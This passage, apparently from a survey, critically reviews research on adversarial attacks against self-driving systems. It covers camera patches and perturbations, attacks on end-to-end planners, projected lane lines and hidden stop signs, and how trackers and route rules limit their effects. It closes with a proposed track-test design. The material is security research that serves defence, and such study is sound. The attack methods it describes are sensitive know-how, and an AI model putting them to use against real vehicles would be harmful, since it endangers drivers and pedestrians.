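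NEAT's result is harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues suggest that its PID controller probably absorbed the patch's effect once the rules were turned off. But the same controller passed on a constant false direction, so it doesn't block all steering errors. The patch only made the network predict a weaker right turn, and that error may have been too small or too brief to move the car out of its lane.

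The difference between stopping and steering probably arises because the rule compares the planned direction with the route, and a stationary car has not left the route. A rule against unexplained stops would be harder to write, because a car often has to stop for something that isn't on the map.

Wong and colleagues calculated from the routes alone that TCP's rule makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. Attacks could also fail in the remaining locations, because other parts of the agent could still compensate for the error. Rails would be a useful comparison because it receives no route points, but the published steering results are only for TCP and NEAT.

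The rule works only if the car knows its own position. Wong and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the satellite signal. If the position were wrong, the same rule could override a correct plan and steer the car off the road. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such rules caused driving errors without any attack.

### Disturbed camera images in traffic

*AD²* tested two other agents in CARLA, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130 m route with dense traffic. Both combine camera images with LiDAR data. The attacks changed only the camera images, and the attacker had no access to the agents.

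Two of the attacks imitated the camera interference used in the tests of learned trackers, which was blur caused by sound and coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic signals. The third slightly changed the pixels to create false objects. Each attack disturbed every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, the last being slightly less than twice per second. The researchers measured the effect with the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. For example, when the blur affected every eleventh frame, Transfuser completed the route but collided with vehicles twice, so it scored 100 × 0.6² = 36.

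The table gives the scores when the attack affected every frame, every fourth frame and every eleventh frame.

| Attack | Transfuser: 1st / 4th / 11th | Interfuser: 1st / 4th / 11th |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | 0.1 / 18 / 36 | 1.5 / 26.1 / 70 |
| False objects, weaker | 23.4 / 1.1 / 60 | 70 / 70 / 42 |
| False objects, stronger | 5.4 / 21.6 / 60 | 50 / 35 / 42 |
| Stripes, low severity | 13.0 / 13.0 / 60 | 70 / 100 / 60 |
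| Stripes, medium severity | 69.9 / 100 / 21.6 | 100 / 42 / 70 |
| Stripes, high severity | 0.3 / 100 / 21.6 | 60 / 12.6 / 100 |

The attacked cars committed at least one infraction in 29 of the 36 runs, and neither car committed any in its run without an attack. So the disturbed images affected the driving in many cases, even though the LiDAR data remained correct. This fits the earlier finding that adding a sensor doesn't guarantee that a fusion network will rely on it when the camera fails.

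The individual scores are much less reliable. Each appears to come from a single run, because the scores match the penalties for whole numbers of infractions, and one collision with a vehicle lowers a score by 40%. Chance may therefore explain why the severe stripes did no harm to Transfuser when they appeared in every fourth frame but lowered its score to 21.6 when they appeared in every eleventh. One run per agent is also too few to establish how often the agents commit infractions in normal traffic.

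The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 99%, includes very different outcomes. With continuous blur, Transfuser had eleven collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck. With continuous severe stripes, its score was nearly as low, but it had no infractions and completed only 0.26% of the route, about 3 m.

Interfuser has a safety controller that limits its commands using the objects and traffic rules its network predicts. Across the 18 attack settings, Interfuser's score fell on average from 74 to 57, while Transfuser's fell from 100 to 35. *AD²* attributes the smaller drop to the safety controller. This is plausible, but the two agents also have different networks, and *AD²* didn't run Interfuser with the controller switched off. Wong and colleagues did run this kind of test on TCP's rules.

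The controller also made the car slow. Without an attack, Interfuser stopped unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Under most of the attacks it completed the route, and in three runs it scored 100, better than without an attack. Comparing infractions avoids this problem. Interfuser committed infractions in 15 of 18 attacked runs, compared with 14 for Transfuser, but Interfuser's infractions were usually less serious, often just running one red light.

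*AD²* also presents a detector for such attacks. It compares the images from three cameras with overlapping views, then compares two successive sets of images. An attack may make the overlapping views inconsistent or cause an abrupt change from one frame to the next. The detector has 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision on a graphics card. It classified all 4,450 test examples correctly, while a network about twenty times larger achieved 98.1%.

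The researchers trained the detector on the same three attacks, although on a different route, so the perfect score doesn't show whether it would recognise a new attack or one designed to evade it. The detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal examples, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, which at 20 frames per second would mean one every 30 seconds. The researchers suggest responding to an alarm by switching to a backup controller that parks the car, but they didn't test whether this would prevent the collisions.

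### Planners that choose from a list of paths

Some newer end-to-end models score a fixed list of possible paths and choose the highest-scoring one. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such planners. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 typical paths and refines them before scoring. The other three are versions of GTRS, with lists of 4,096 to 16,384 paths.

When a planner chooses one path from a list, a small error in the scores can cause a large change in driving. Suppose the planner gives a score of 2.1 to staying behind a slow car and 2.0 to continuing at full speed. If the attack lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06, the planner switches to the second path. A planner that averaged the two paths would slow down slightly less, but this one doesn't slow down at all. After choosing a path, none of the four planners uses a hand-written rule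 to check it for collisions.

The paper also offers a mathematical argument for this weakness. Let m be the safe path's lead over a dangerous one. If the attack changes the network's internal features by ‖ΔZ‖, and this can change any score by at most L‖ΔZ‖, the choice can switch only if:

2L‖ΔZ‖ ≥ m

The inequality establishes only that a change below this limit will not switch the path. Bouzidi and colleagues describe a change above the limit as sufficient to switch it, but such a change might alter both scores equally and leave the choice the same. Their other formulas are also upper limits on how far the path can move, so evidence that the network enlarges errors has to come from the experiments.

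The attack, DERAIL, adds a faint perturbation to the front camera's image. It uses the network's internals to push the planner towards driving fast at obstacles, leaving the road and braking suddenly. The researchers compared it with an attack that changes the image features as much as possible, regardless of the effect on the planned path. Both attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. The table gives the share of test scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the car's fault.

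| Planner | No attack | Features changed as much as possible | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 16.0% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 11.2% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 5.7% | 25.8% |

General damage to DiffusionDrive's features had almost no effect on its plans and didn't lower its overall planning score, so a large error inside an end-to-end network doesn't necessarily change the plan. With the same limit on pixel changes, DERAIL reduced that score by 60%. The attack was much more effective when its design took the later stages into account, as with stop signs, where redesigned patches worked far better than the originals.

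These results are open-loop. The NAVSIM test gives the planner recorded camera images and calculates whether the car would have collided if it had followed the planned path among the recorded traffic. The planner receives no new images along that path, so the test can't show whether it would have corrected itself or whether the attack would have failed at a different distance.

Computing a perturbation also took one to two seconds per image, and a car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 m in that time. An attacker with access to the camera feed would need much faster hardware to compute a perturbation for every new image.

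A patch avoids this delay because the attacker prepares it in advance. Bouzidi and colleagues designed one patch for all scenes and added it digitally to the image of the nearest car, 5 to 10 m away. It raised the collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6% with DiffusionDrive and from 2.6% to 9.1% with GTRS-Aug. With the other two planners, the rate rose by about one or two percentage points. These results are closer to what a physical attacker could achieve, although the researchers didn't print the patch.

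The paper also reports an attack success rate, which was 100% for DERAIL's image perturbations on all four planners. By the same measure, a patch of random colours succeeded in 42–55% of the recorded drives, although it barely changed the collision rate. The collision rates are therefore more informative.

GTRS-Dense resisted DERAIL best. It scores each path separately for collision risk, staying on the road and other aspects of safety, and Bouzidi and colleagues think these separate scores help it resist the attack. However, GTRS-Aug uses similar safety scores and had a collision rate of 45%. The scores all come from the same image features, so one perturbation can affect them together. The researchers recommend adding a hand-written check of the chosen path that would still run if the attack changed the scores. This check would still need a correct estimate of where the other cars are.

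### Steering errors without a moving car

Larger errors are not necessarily stronger evidence. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) attacked three networks that turn camera images directly into steering and acceleration. Two of them, CILR and CILRS, are older end-to-end models from 2019, and the third is MotionTransformer. The attack adds the same faint perturbation to every frame of a clip to make the network both steer right and accelerate.

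The researchers used 14 clips of 15 to 66 frames, half from CARLA and half from real roads.

| Network | Average steering error | Average acceleration error, expressed as speed |
|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h |

Turning the wheel by 29° in the wrong direction would be serious if it lasted, but this test was also open-loop. On a road, the turn would change the camera's view, and a perturbation designed for the recorded frames might stop working or have a larger effect. The speed figures, including the 22 km/h gain, were calculated from the network's acceleration output, not measured on a car.

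Zhang, Keung and colleagues also designed each perturbation using the same frames they tested it on. This gave their attacker an advantage, because a real attacker wouldn't have those frames before the drive.

MotionTransformer's smaller errors may have to do with its second input, optical flow, which describes how the image moves from frame to frame. The researchers left this input unchanged and suggest that it limited the attack. But optical flow is normally computed from the same camera's images, so an attack on the real image could disturb both inputs. The network also had different training data and test clips, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of motion information.

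Open-loop tests may rank attacks differently from closed-loop ones. DeepManeuver, an earlier attack, was designed for a simulator in which the car responds. On the real-road clips, it changed MotionTransformer's steering by only 0.6° on average and pushed the steering the wrong way in four of seven clips. These results don't show that DeepManeuver would do worse than *UniAda* on a moving car.

Jointly trained systems such as UniAD lie between these networks and the modular pipeline. UniAD has parts for tracking, prediction and planning, but they exchange learned features and are trained together. Its tracker carries learned track queries from frame to frame, as the trackers attacked by FADE do. FADE's tests used standalone trackers, so they don't show whether corrupting these queries in UniAD would change its plan.

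In *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues added noise at the connections between the parts of an end-to-end driving network. According to *AD²*, they needed full access to the system and measured the error in the planned path and the collision rate on recorded data. *Off the Rails* says that earlier work on planners such as UniAD showed only damage to perception, but path error and collision rate both measure the plan. However, the test was open-loop, and an attacker who can only put up a poster beside the road cannot add noise inside the network.

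### Do module boundaries protect the car?

*AD²* describes modular systems as prone to error propagation, but warns that a perturbation can affect the driving of end-to-end systems in ways that are hard to predict. None of these studies compares the two designs by attacking both in the same way, so their results can't establish which is safer.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
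| TCP with and without route rules | Network, road and patch | The rule after the network |
| Rails, NEAT and TCP with stopping patches | Road and attacker's goal | Agent and patch |
| Transfuser and Interfuser | Route, type of attack and timing | Network and safety controller |
| DERAIL and the feature attack on one planner | Planner, recorded scenes and pixel limit | Attacker's objective |
| DERAIL on four planners | Attacker's objective and pixel limit | Planner and resulting perturbation |

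The TCP comparison isolates the effect of one safeguard, which acts after the network and would work equally well after a modular planner. It is evidence for checking a plan against independent information, not for or against separating perception from planning. The other comparisons are all between end-to-end systems or between attacks on the same system.

Blurred images caused many collisions when Transfuser was driving, whereas the original attacks in the stop-sign simulations never made a car with Apollo's tracker run the sign when it could brake hard. Comparing these results would be misleading, because the stickers covered only one sign while the blur affected every camera image. A modular car would probably also drive badly if its cameras were blurred in every frame, since a tracker cannot make up for detections that keep failing.

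A fair comparison of a modular and an end-to-end car would use the same cameras, routes and physical patch area for both, with equal effort put into designing a patch for each. It would also need runs without an attack, because a system that often fails anyway can appear vulnerable when it is only unreliable. Removing the tracker from the modular car, or adding a route rule to the end-to-end one, would then show how much each safeguard contributes.

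End-to-end networks may be easier targets for an attacker who knows their internals, because the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the planned path and adjust the image accordingly, as DERAIL does. A conventional tracker interrupts this calculation with yes-or-no decisions about matching, creating and deleting tracks. Wang and colleagues had to work out separately at which distances a stop-sign attack should succeed, and Jia and colleagues where to place a false box so that the tracker would follow it.

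But the calculation covers only the parts of the system that the attacker includes. Wong and colleagues optimised their steering patches to change the waypoints, and the patches did so, but TCP's route rule, which the optimisation had left out, kept the car in its lane.

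## Tests on physical vehicles and the coverage of published studies

The test of TCP's route rule took place in a simulator, like most closed-loop tests so far. On a physical vehicle, the computer may not finish its calculations in time, the motors respond with a delay, and the lighting changes during the drive.

### Small robot cars

In March 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reported very small-scale closed-loop tests on real hardware. The measurements come from the Yahboom X3, a research robot with a single camera, driving at 1–2 m/s (2–4 mph) on an indoor track. A neural network chooses a point on the road to aim for, and a controller steers in proportion to that point's horizontal position. The robot has no tracker to filter out a wrong output from the network.

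The researchers ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. They measured steering deviation, the average absolute difference between the steering command under attack and the mean command in runs without an attack.

| Disturbance | Steering deviation | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – |
| Delayed camera images | 0.067 | −75% |
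| Random noise in the image | 0.196 | −1% |
| One-step adversarial perturbation | 0.272 | −21% |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.274 | +4% |
| Synthetic road image instead of the camera's | 0.342 | −1% |
| Ten-step adversarial perturbation | 0.419 | −69% |

All the attacks changed the steering command, but the researchers didn't measure the robot's actual path, lane departures or collisions. The average steering deviation is also hard to translate into a change in path. A robot that steers 0.27 too far left for eight seconds has the same average deviation as one that alternates between 0.27 left and 0.27 right, but the first may leave its lane while the second weaves within it. According to the paper, the ten-step attack often made the steering oscillate.

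The adversarial perturbations could change each pixel by up to about 57 levels out of 255, seven times the limit for DERAIL. The ten-step attack began with a random pattern within the 57-level limit. At the published step size, the optimisation could change each pixel by only a tenth of that limit, so most of the perturbation was probably random noise. The one-step attack had a larger effect than plain noise, but chance could explain the difference over ten trials, and the two disturbances may have differed in strength.

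The projected lane lines are closest to what an outside attacker could do. The other attacks in the table altered data inside the robot's software, so an attacker would first have to break into it. The projection changed the steering about as much as the one-step perturbation did. However, the researchers controlled the lighting, and they warn that the results may not apply to larger vehicles with several sensors and different controllers.

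### Production cars

Researchers had tested attacks on full-size cars several years earlier. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) summarise two such experiments in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*.

- Jing and colleagues (2021) put three white dots on the road to imitate a lane marking. A Tesla Model S mistook them for a real line and followed them towards oncoming traffic.
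- Nassi and colleagues (2020) projected images of people and traffic signs onto roads and other flat surfaces. They tested a Tesla Model X and a Renault Captur with a Mobileye 630 driver-assistance system. The reported effects include braking, slowing down and following false lane lines.

These experiments are strong evidence that a visual attack can affect a commercial driving system, because neither group knew the internals of the networks it attacked. Shen and colleagues classify both as closed-loop tests. The system controlled only the steering in the lane experiment, but it also controlled the throttle and brakes in the projection experiment.

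Physical tests that attack lane keeping or project an image of a person are weaker evidence about patches that hide an object. Lane keeping does not use the object tracker, so attacks on it do not test whether a detection error survives tracking. A projected person looks like a person, so a detector that reports one is doing what it was trained to do. A sticker that hides a stop sign has to keep the detector from recognising a real object for long enough to affect the driving.

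Both experiments are also at least five years old, so they provide little evidence about current software. They show what an attacker could make these cars do but don't measure how often anyone has tried it on a public road.

### When the car remembers a sign

Hiding a sign is harder if the car has already recognised it. In Shen and colleagues' demonstration of the PASS simulator, for example, the ShapeShifter attack hid the stop sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m. Even so, the simulated car ran the sign at 10 mph but never at 15 to 30 mph. The other two attacks they reproduced, RP2 and SIB, caused no violations at any of these speeds.

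Shen and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the tracker, which used the settings recommended by Zhu and colleagues. The tracker had created a track of the sign from farther away, and that track was still active when the detector lost the sign close up.

The speeds fit this explanation. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, the tracker keeps a track for two seconds without a detection. At a constant 10 mph, the car takes 2.2 seconds to cover the last 10 m, so if the sign goes undetected throughout, the tracker can delete the track before the car reaches it. At 15 mph the car takes 1.5 seconds, and the tracker keeps the track. A slower car is therefore easier to attack here, whereas in Wang and colleagues' simulations it was harder to attack. Wang and colleagues' redesigned patches hid the sign from farther away, so the tracker often had no track to keep.

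Software could also remember a sign until the car has passed its location. Suppose a car approaches an attacked sign from 40 m away, and the tracker has a 10% chance of confirming the sign in each 5 m stretch. If these chances are independent, the tracker will confirm the sign at least once in 57% of approaches. Apollo's memory lasts six frames, or 4 m at 30 mph, so a track from the start of the approach would expire, and the car would depend mostly on the last stretch before it has to brake.

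The same memory would make false signs more dangerous. If a poster has a 10% chance per stretch of being detected as a stop sign, the car would store a false sign in 57% of approaches and might brake for it even after the detector no longer reports a sign. A system that remembers signs by location therefore needs a way to remove one when later images contradict it. But if a few missed detections are enough to remove a sign, the memory no longer protects against hiding attacks.

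### How few studies measure driving

Few tests include the whole vehicle. Shen and colleagues analysed 53 papers, mostly from 2017 to 2021, and recorded 63 entries for attacks and defences. Only 16 entries (25.4%) included a system-level evaluation, in simulation or on a real vehicle. The share was 7.4% for attacks and defences involving camera-based object detection, the most studied component. In comparable surveys, the share was 100% for attacks on drones and 94% for attacks on speech and speaker recognition.

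Shen and colleagues list only three works with real-vehicle tests: the lane-marking and projection experiments and an attack on radar. Cost is one reason there are so few. They put the price of a suitable research vehicle at about $250,000, and a team also needs a test site and protection against accidents.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues looked specifically for attacks that caused a system-level failure. Their search covered January 2017 to January 2024.

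| Stage of selection | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Database search | 9,748 |
| Filtering by journal or conference | 1,125 |
| Reading titles | 83 |
| Reading abstracts | 30 |
| Adding papers through citations | 50 |
| Reading the full papers | 21 |

The search required only words for an autonomous vehicle and an attack, so many of the 9,748 results had nothing to do with perception. Comparing the 21 papers with that total therefore doesn't show how rarely researchers test effects on driving.

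Of the 21 papers, 18 concern cars and three concern drones. Most experiments took place in simulation, and the survey's tables list only two that targeted a production car. In 18 of the 21 papers, at least one attack relied on white-box access to the model. Nearly all the attackers treated the rest of the vehicle as a black box, so they designed the attack around the model and then observed whether the error carried through.

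Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded papers that tested an attack on an autonomous vehicle but reported no system-level failure. All 21 papers they kept therefore report at least one such failure, so they cannot be used to estimate how often attacks carry through.

The survey divides the papers fairly evenly between systems with and without sensor fusion and concludes that fusion remains vulnerable. This conclusion also needs to be read with care. The survey classifies Wang and colleagues' stop-sign simulation as a test of a fusion system, apparently because Apollo can combine sensors, but the simulated car detected the sign using only its camera.

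### A graph of possible paths

Even when no one has measured the whole chain, experts can work out which steps an error would have to pass through. Zhang, Luo and colleagues did this for attacks from 121 papers, using a System Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes are attacks, errors in the vehicle's components and physical consequences such as a collision. Each link has a condition that must hold for one node to lead to the next.

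The nodes have a precision rating, which describes how well the attacker controls the error. Continuity is low if the error lasts for one frame, medium if it affects several frames but not reliably, and high if it occurs in every frame. Distance describes how far from the vehicle the error has its effect. Other ratings cover the size of the error, whether the vehicle is moving and whether the error changes over time.

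Consider a patch on the back of a car that hijacks the car's track:

1. The patch displaces the car's detected box. The graph rates this error as high in precision and medium in continuity. Under the graph's rules, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames can have at most medium continuity.
2. The error passes to the tracker if the vehicle relies on its camera alone. The tracking link needs only medium continuity, but the false position must change over time.
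3. The tracker fills the gaps between false detections, which raises continuity to high.
4. The error passes to trajectory prediction, which requires high continuity. Without the tracker's contribution, the path would end here.
5. The predictor extends the false movement into the future, which can turn a conflict at medium distance into a close one. The planner then brakes, or fails to avoid a real car.

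This path matches the mechanism that Jia and colleagues demonstrated, and its conditions identify where a defence could break the chain.

But the graph is based on expert judgement, not measurement. The researchers corrected it using feedback from 15 other experts. Its links have no probabilities, so it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed. If an error has a 90% chance of passing each of the five links from the patch to the braking, the attack succeeds 59% of the time. If the chance is 50% per link, it succeeds 3% of the time.

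Some ratings are also debatable, such as *ControlLoc*'s high rating for precision. Another rule limits precision to medium when the attacker cannot control real-world conditions that affect accuracy. Lighting is one such condition, and the printed patch worked less often in dim light.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues present a graph with one representative path for each category of attack. The path for hidden traffic signs leads from a patch to a traffic violation, provided the scenario is suitable and the car has no map data. This path could describe both the original stop-sign attacks, which usually failed in simulation, and the redesigned ones, which usually succeeded. The graph also leaves out end-to-end driving models.

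### How the weaknesses affect the results

Simulation adds more uncertainty than the published checks suggest. To test whether PASS was realistic, Shen and colleagues compared detection results for ShapeShifter in the simulator with those from 20 physical drives. The average correlation was 0.75, and they concluded the simulator was realistic enough for this kind of research.

However, correlation measures whether two sets of results rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose the detector finds a printed sign in 10%, 30% and 50% of frames as the car approaches, and a simulated one in 50%, 70% and 90%. The correlation is perfect, but the simulated car is much more likely to stop. Detection usually improves as the car approaches, both in simulation and on the road, which raises the correlation even if the simulator represents the attack badly. Simulation can also make an attack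 look stronger than it is, as it probably did in the *AdROD* tests, where the simulated patch was probably stronger than the printed one.

Moderate effects are hard to detect with few runs. A researcher needs about 60 runs with the attack and 60 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in violations from 10% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Many of the closed-loop studies used ten runs or fewer per condition. That is enough to distinguish an attack that almost always works from one that almost never does, but not to rank attacks, trackers or defences with similar results.

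The exact success rates are a poor guide to current cars because they come from tests on old detectors. A patch for YOLO v2 may not fool a newer network, but an attacker could design another patch for that network, so it is unclear whether the published rates are too high or too low for current cars. The calculations of braking distance and track deletion go out of date more slowly because they apply whichever detector the car uses.

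Simplified driving software probably makes attacks look more effective, because the parts researchers leave out are often checks, such as maps, other sensors and rules like those in Apollo that limit trajectory prediction. But a simplified test can also miss errors that only a complete system produces, such as a mismatch between delayed LiDAR data and camera images.

Selective publication probably has a similar effect. Suppose researchers test 100 attacks and 30 of them change the driving. If they publish 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, readers will find 24 successes and 14 failures, an apparent success rate of 63% instead of 30%. A survey that includes only successes increases this bias. The bias doesn't always favour successful attacks, because an unexpected failure can also be worth publishing, as Wang and colleagues' first stop-sign result was.

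Other groups often cannot check the results either. Shen and colleagues found source code for only seven of 34 papers from security conferences.

### A test that would avoid these faults

A stop-sign test on a closed track would be the most practical first experiment, because the car can run the sign there without hitting anyone. The car should be full-size, with current driving software and all its usual sensors and maps. The experimenters would test a clean printed sign, one with an adversarial pattern, and one with a random pattern of the same size and colours. Including the random pattern would show whether any large sticker has the same effect as the adversarial one.

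With three speeds and 60 approaches for each combination of sign and speed, the test would need 540 approaches, or 45 hours of driving at five minutes each. The experimenters should spread the approaches over several days and locations and vary the order of the signs, because approaches made in the same afternoon light are not independent tests. Tests with pedestrians or other cars would need soft dummies and take longer to set up.

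The main result would be how often the car crosses the stop line with each sign. The car should also record its detections, tracks, planned paths and brake commands, so the experimenters can find where each error stopped or grew. They could then switch off one safeguard, such as the map or the tracker's long memory, and repeat the test, as Wong and colleagues did with TCP's route rule.

One team should design a patch with full knowledge of the detector, and another should design one without that knowledge. A third team with no stake in the attack should run the test, publish its plan in advance and report every attack it tries, including those that fail. Before the first drive, it should simulate the same approaches and publish the predicted violation rates. Comparing these rates with the track results would show how well the simulator predicts whether the car stops, which is the outcome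 that matters for safety.
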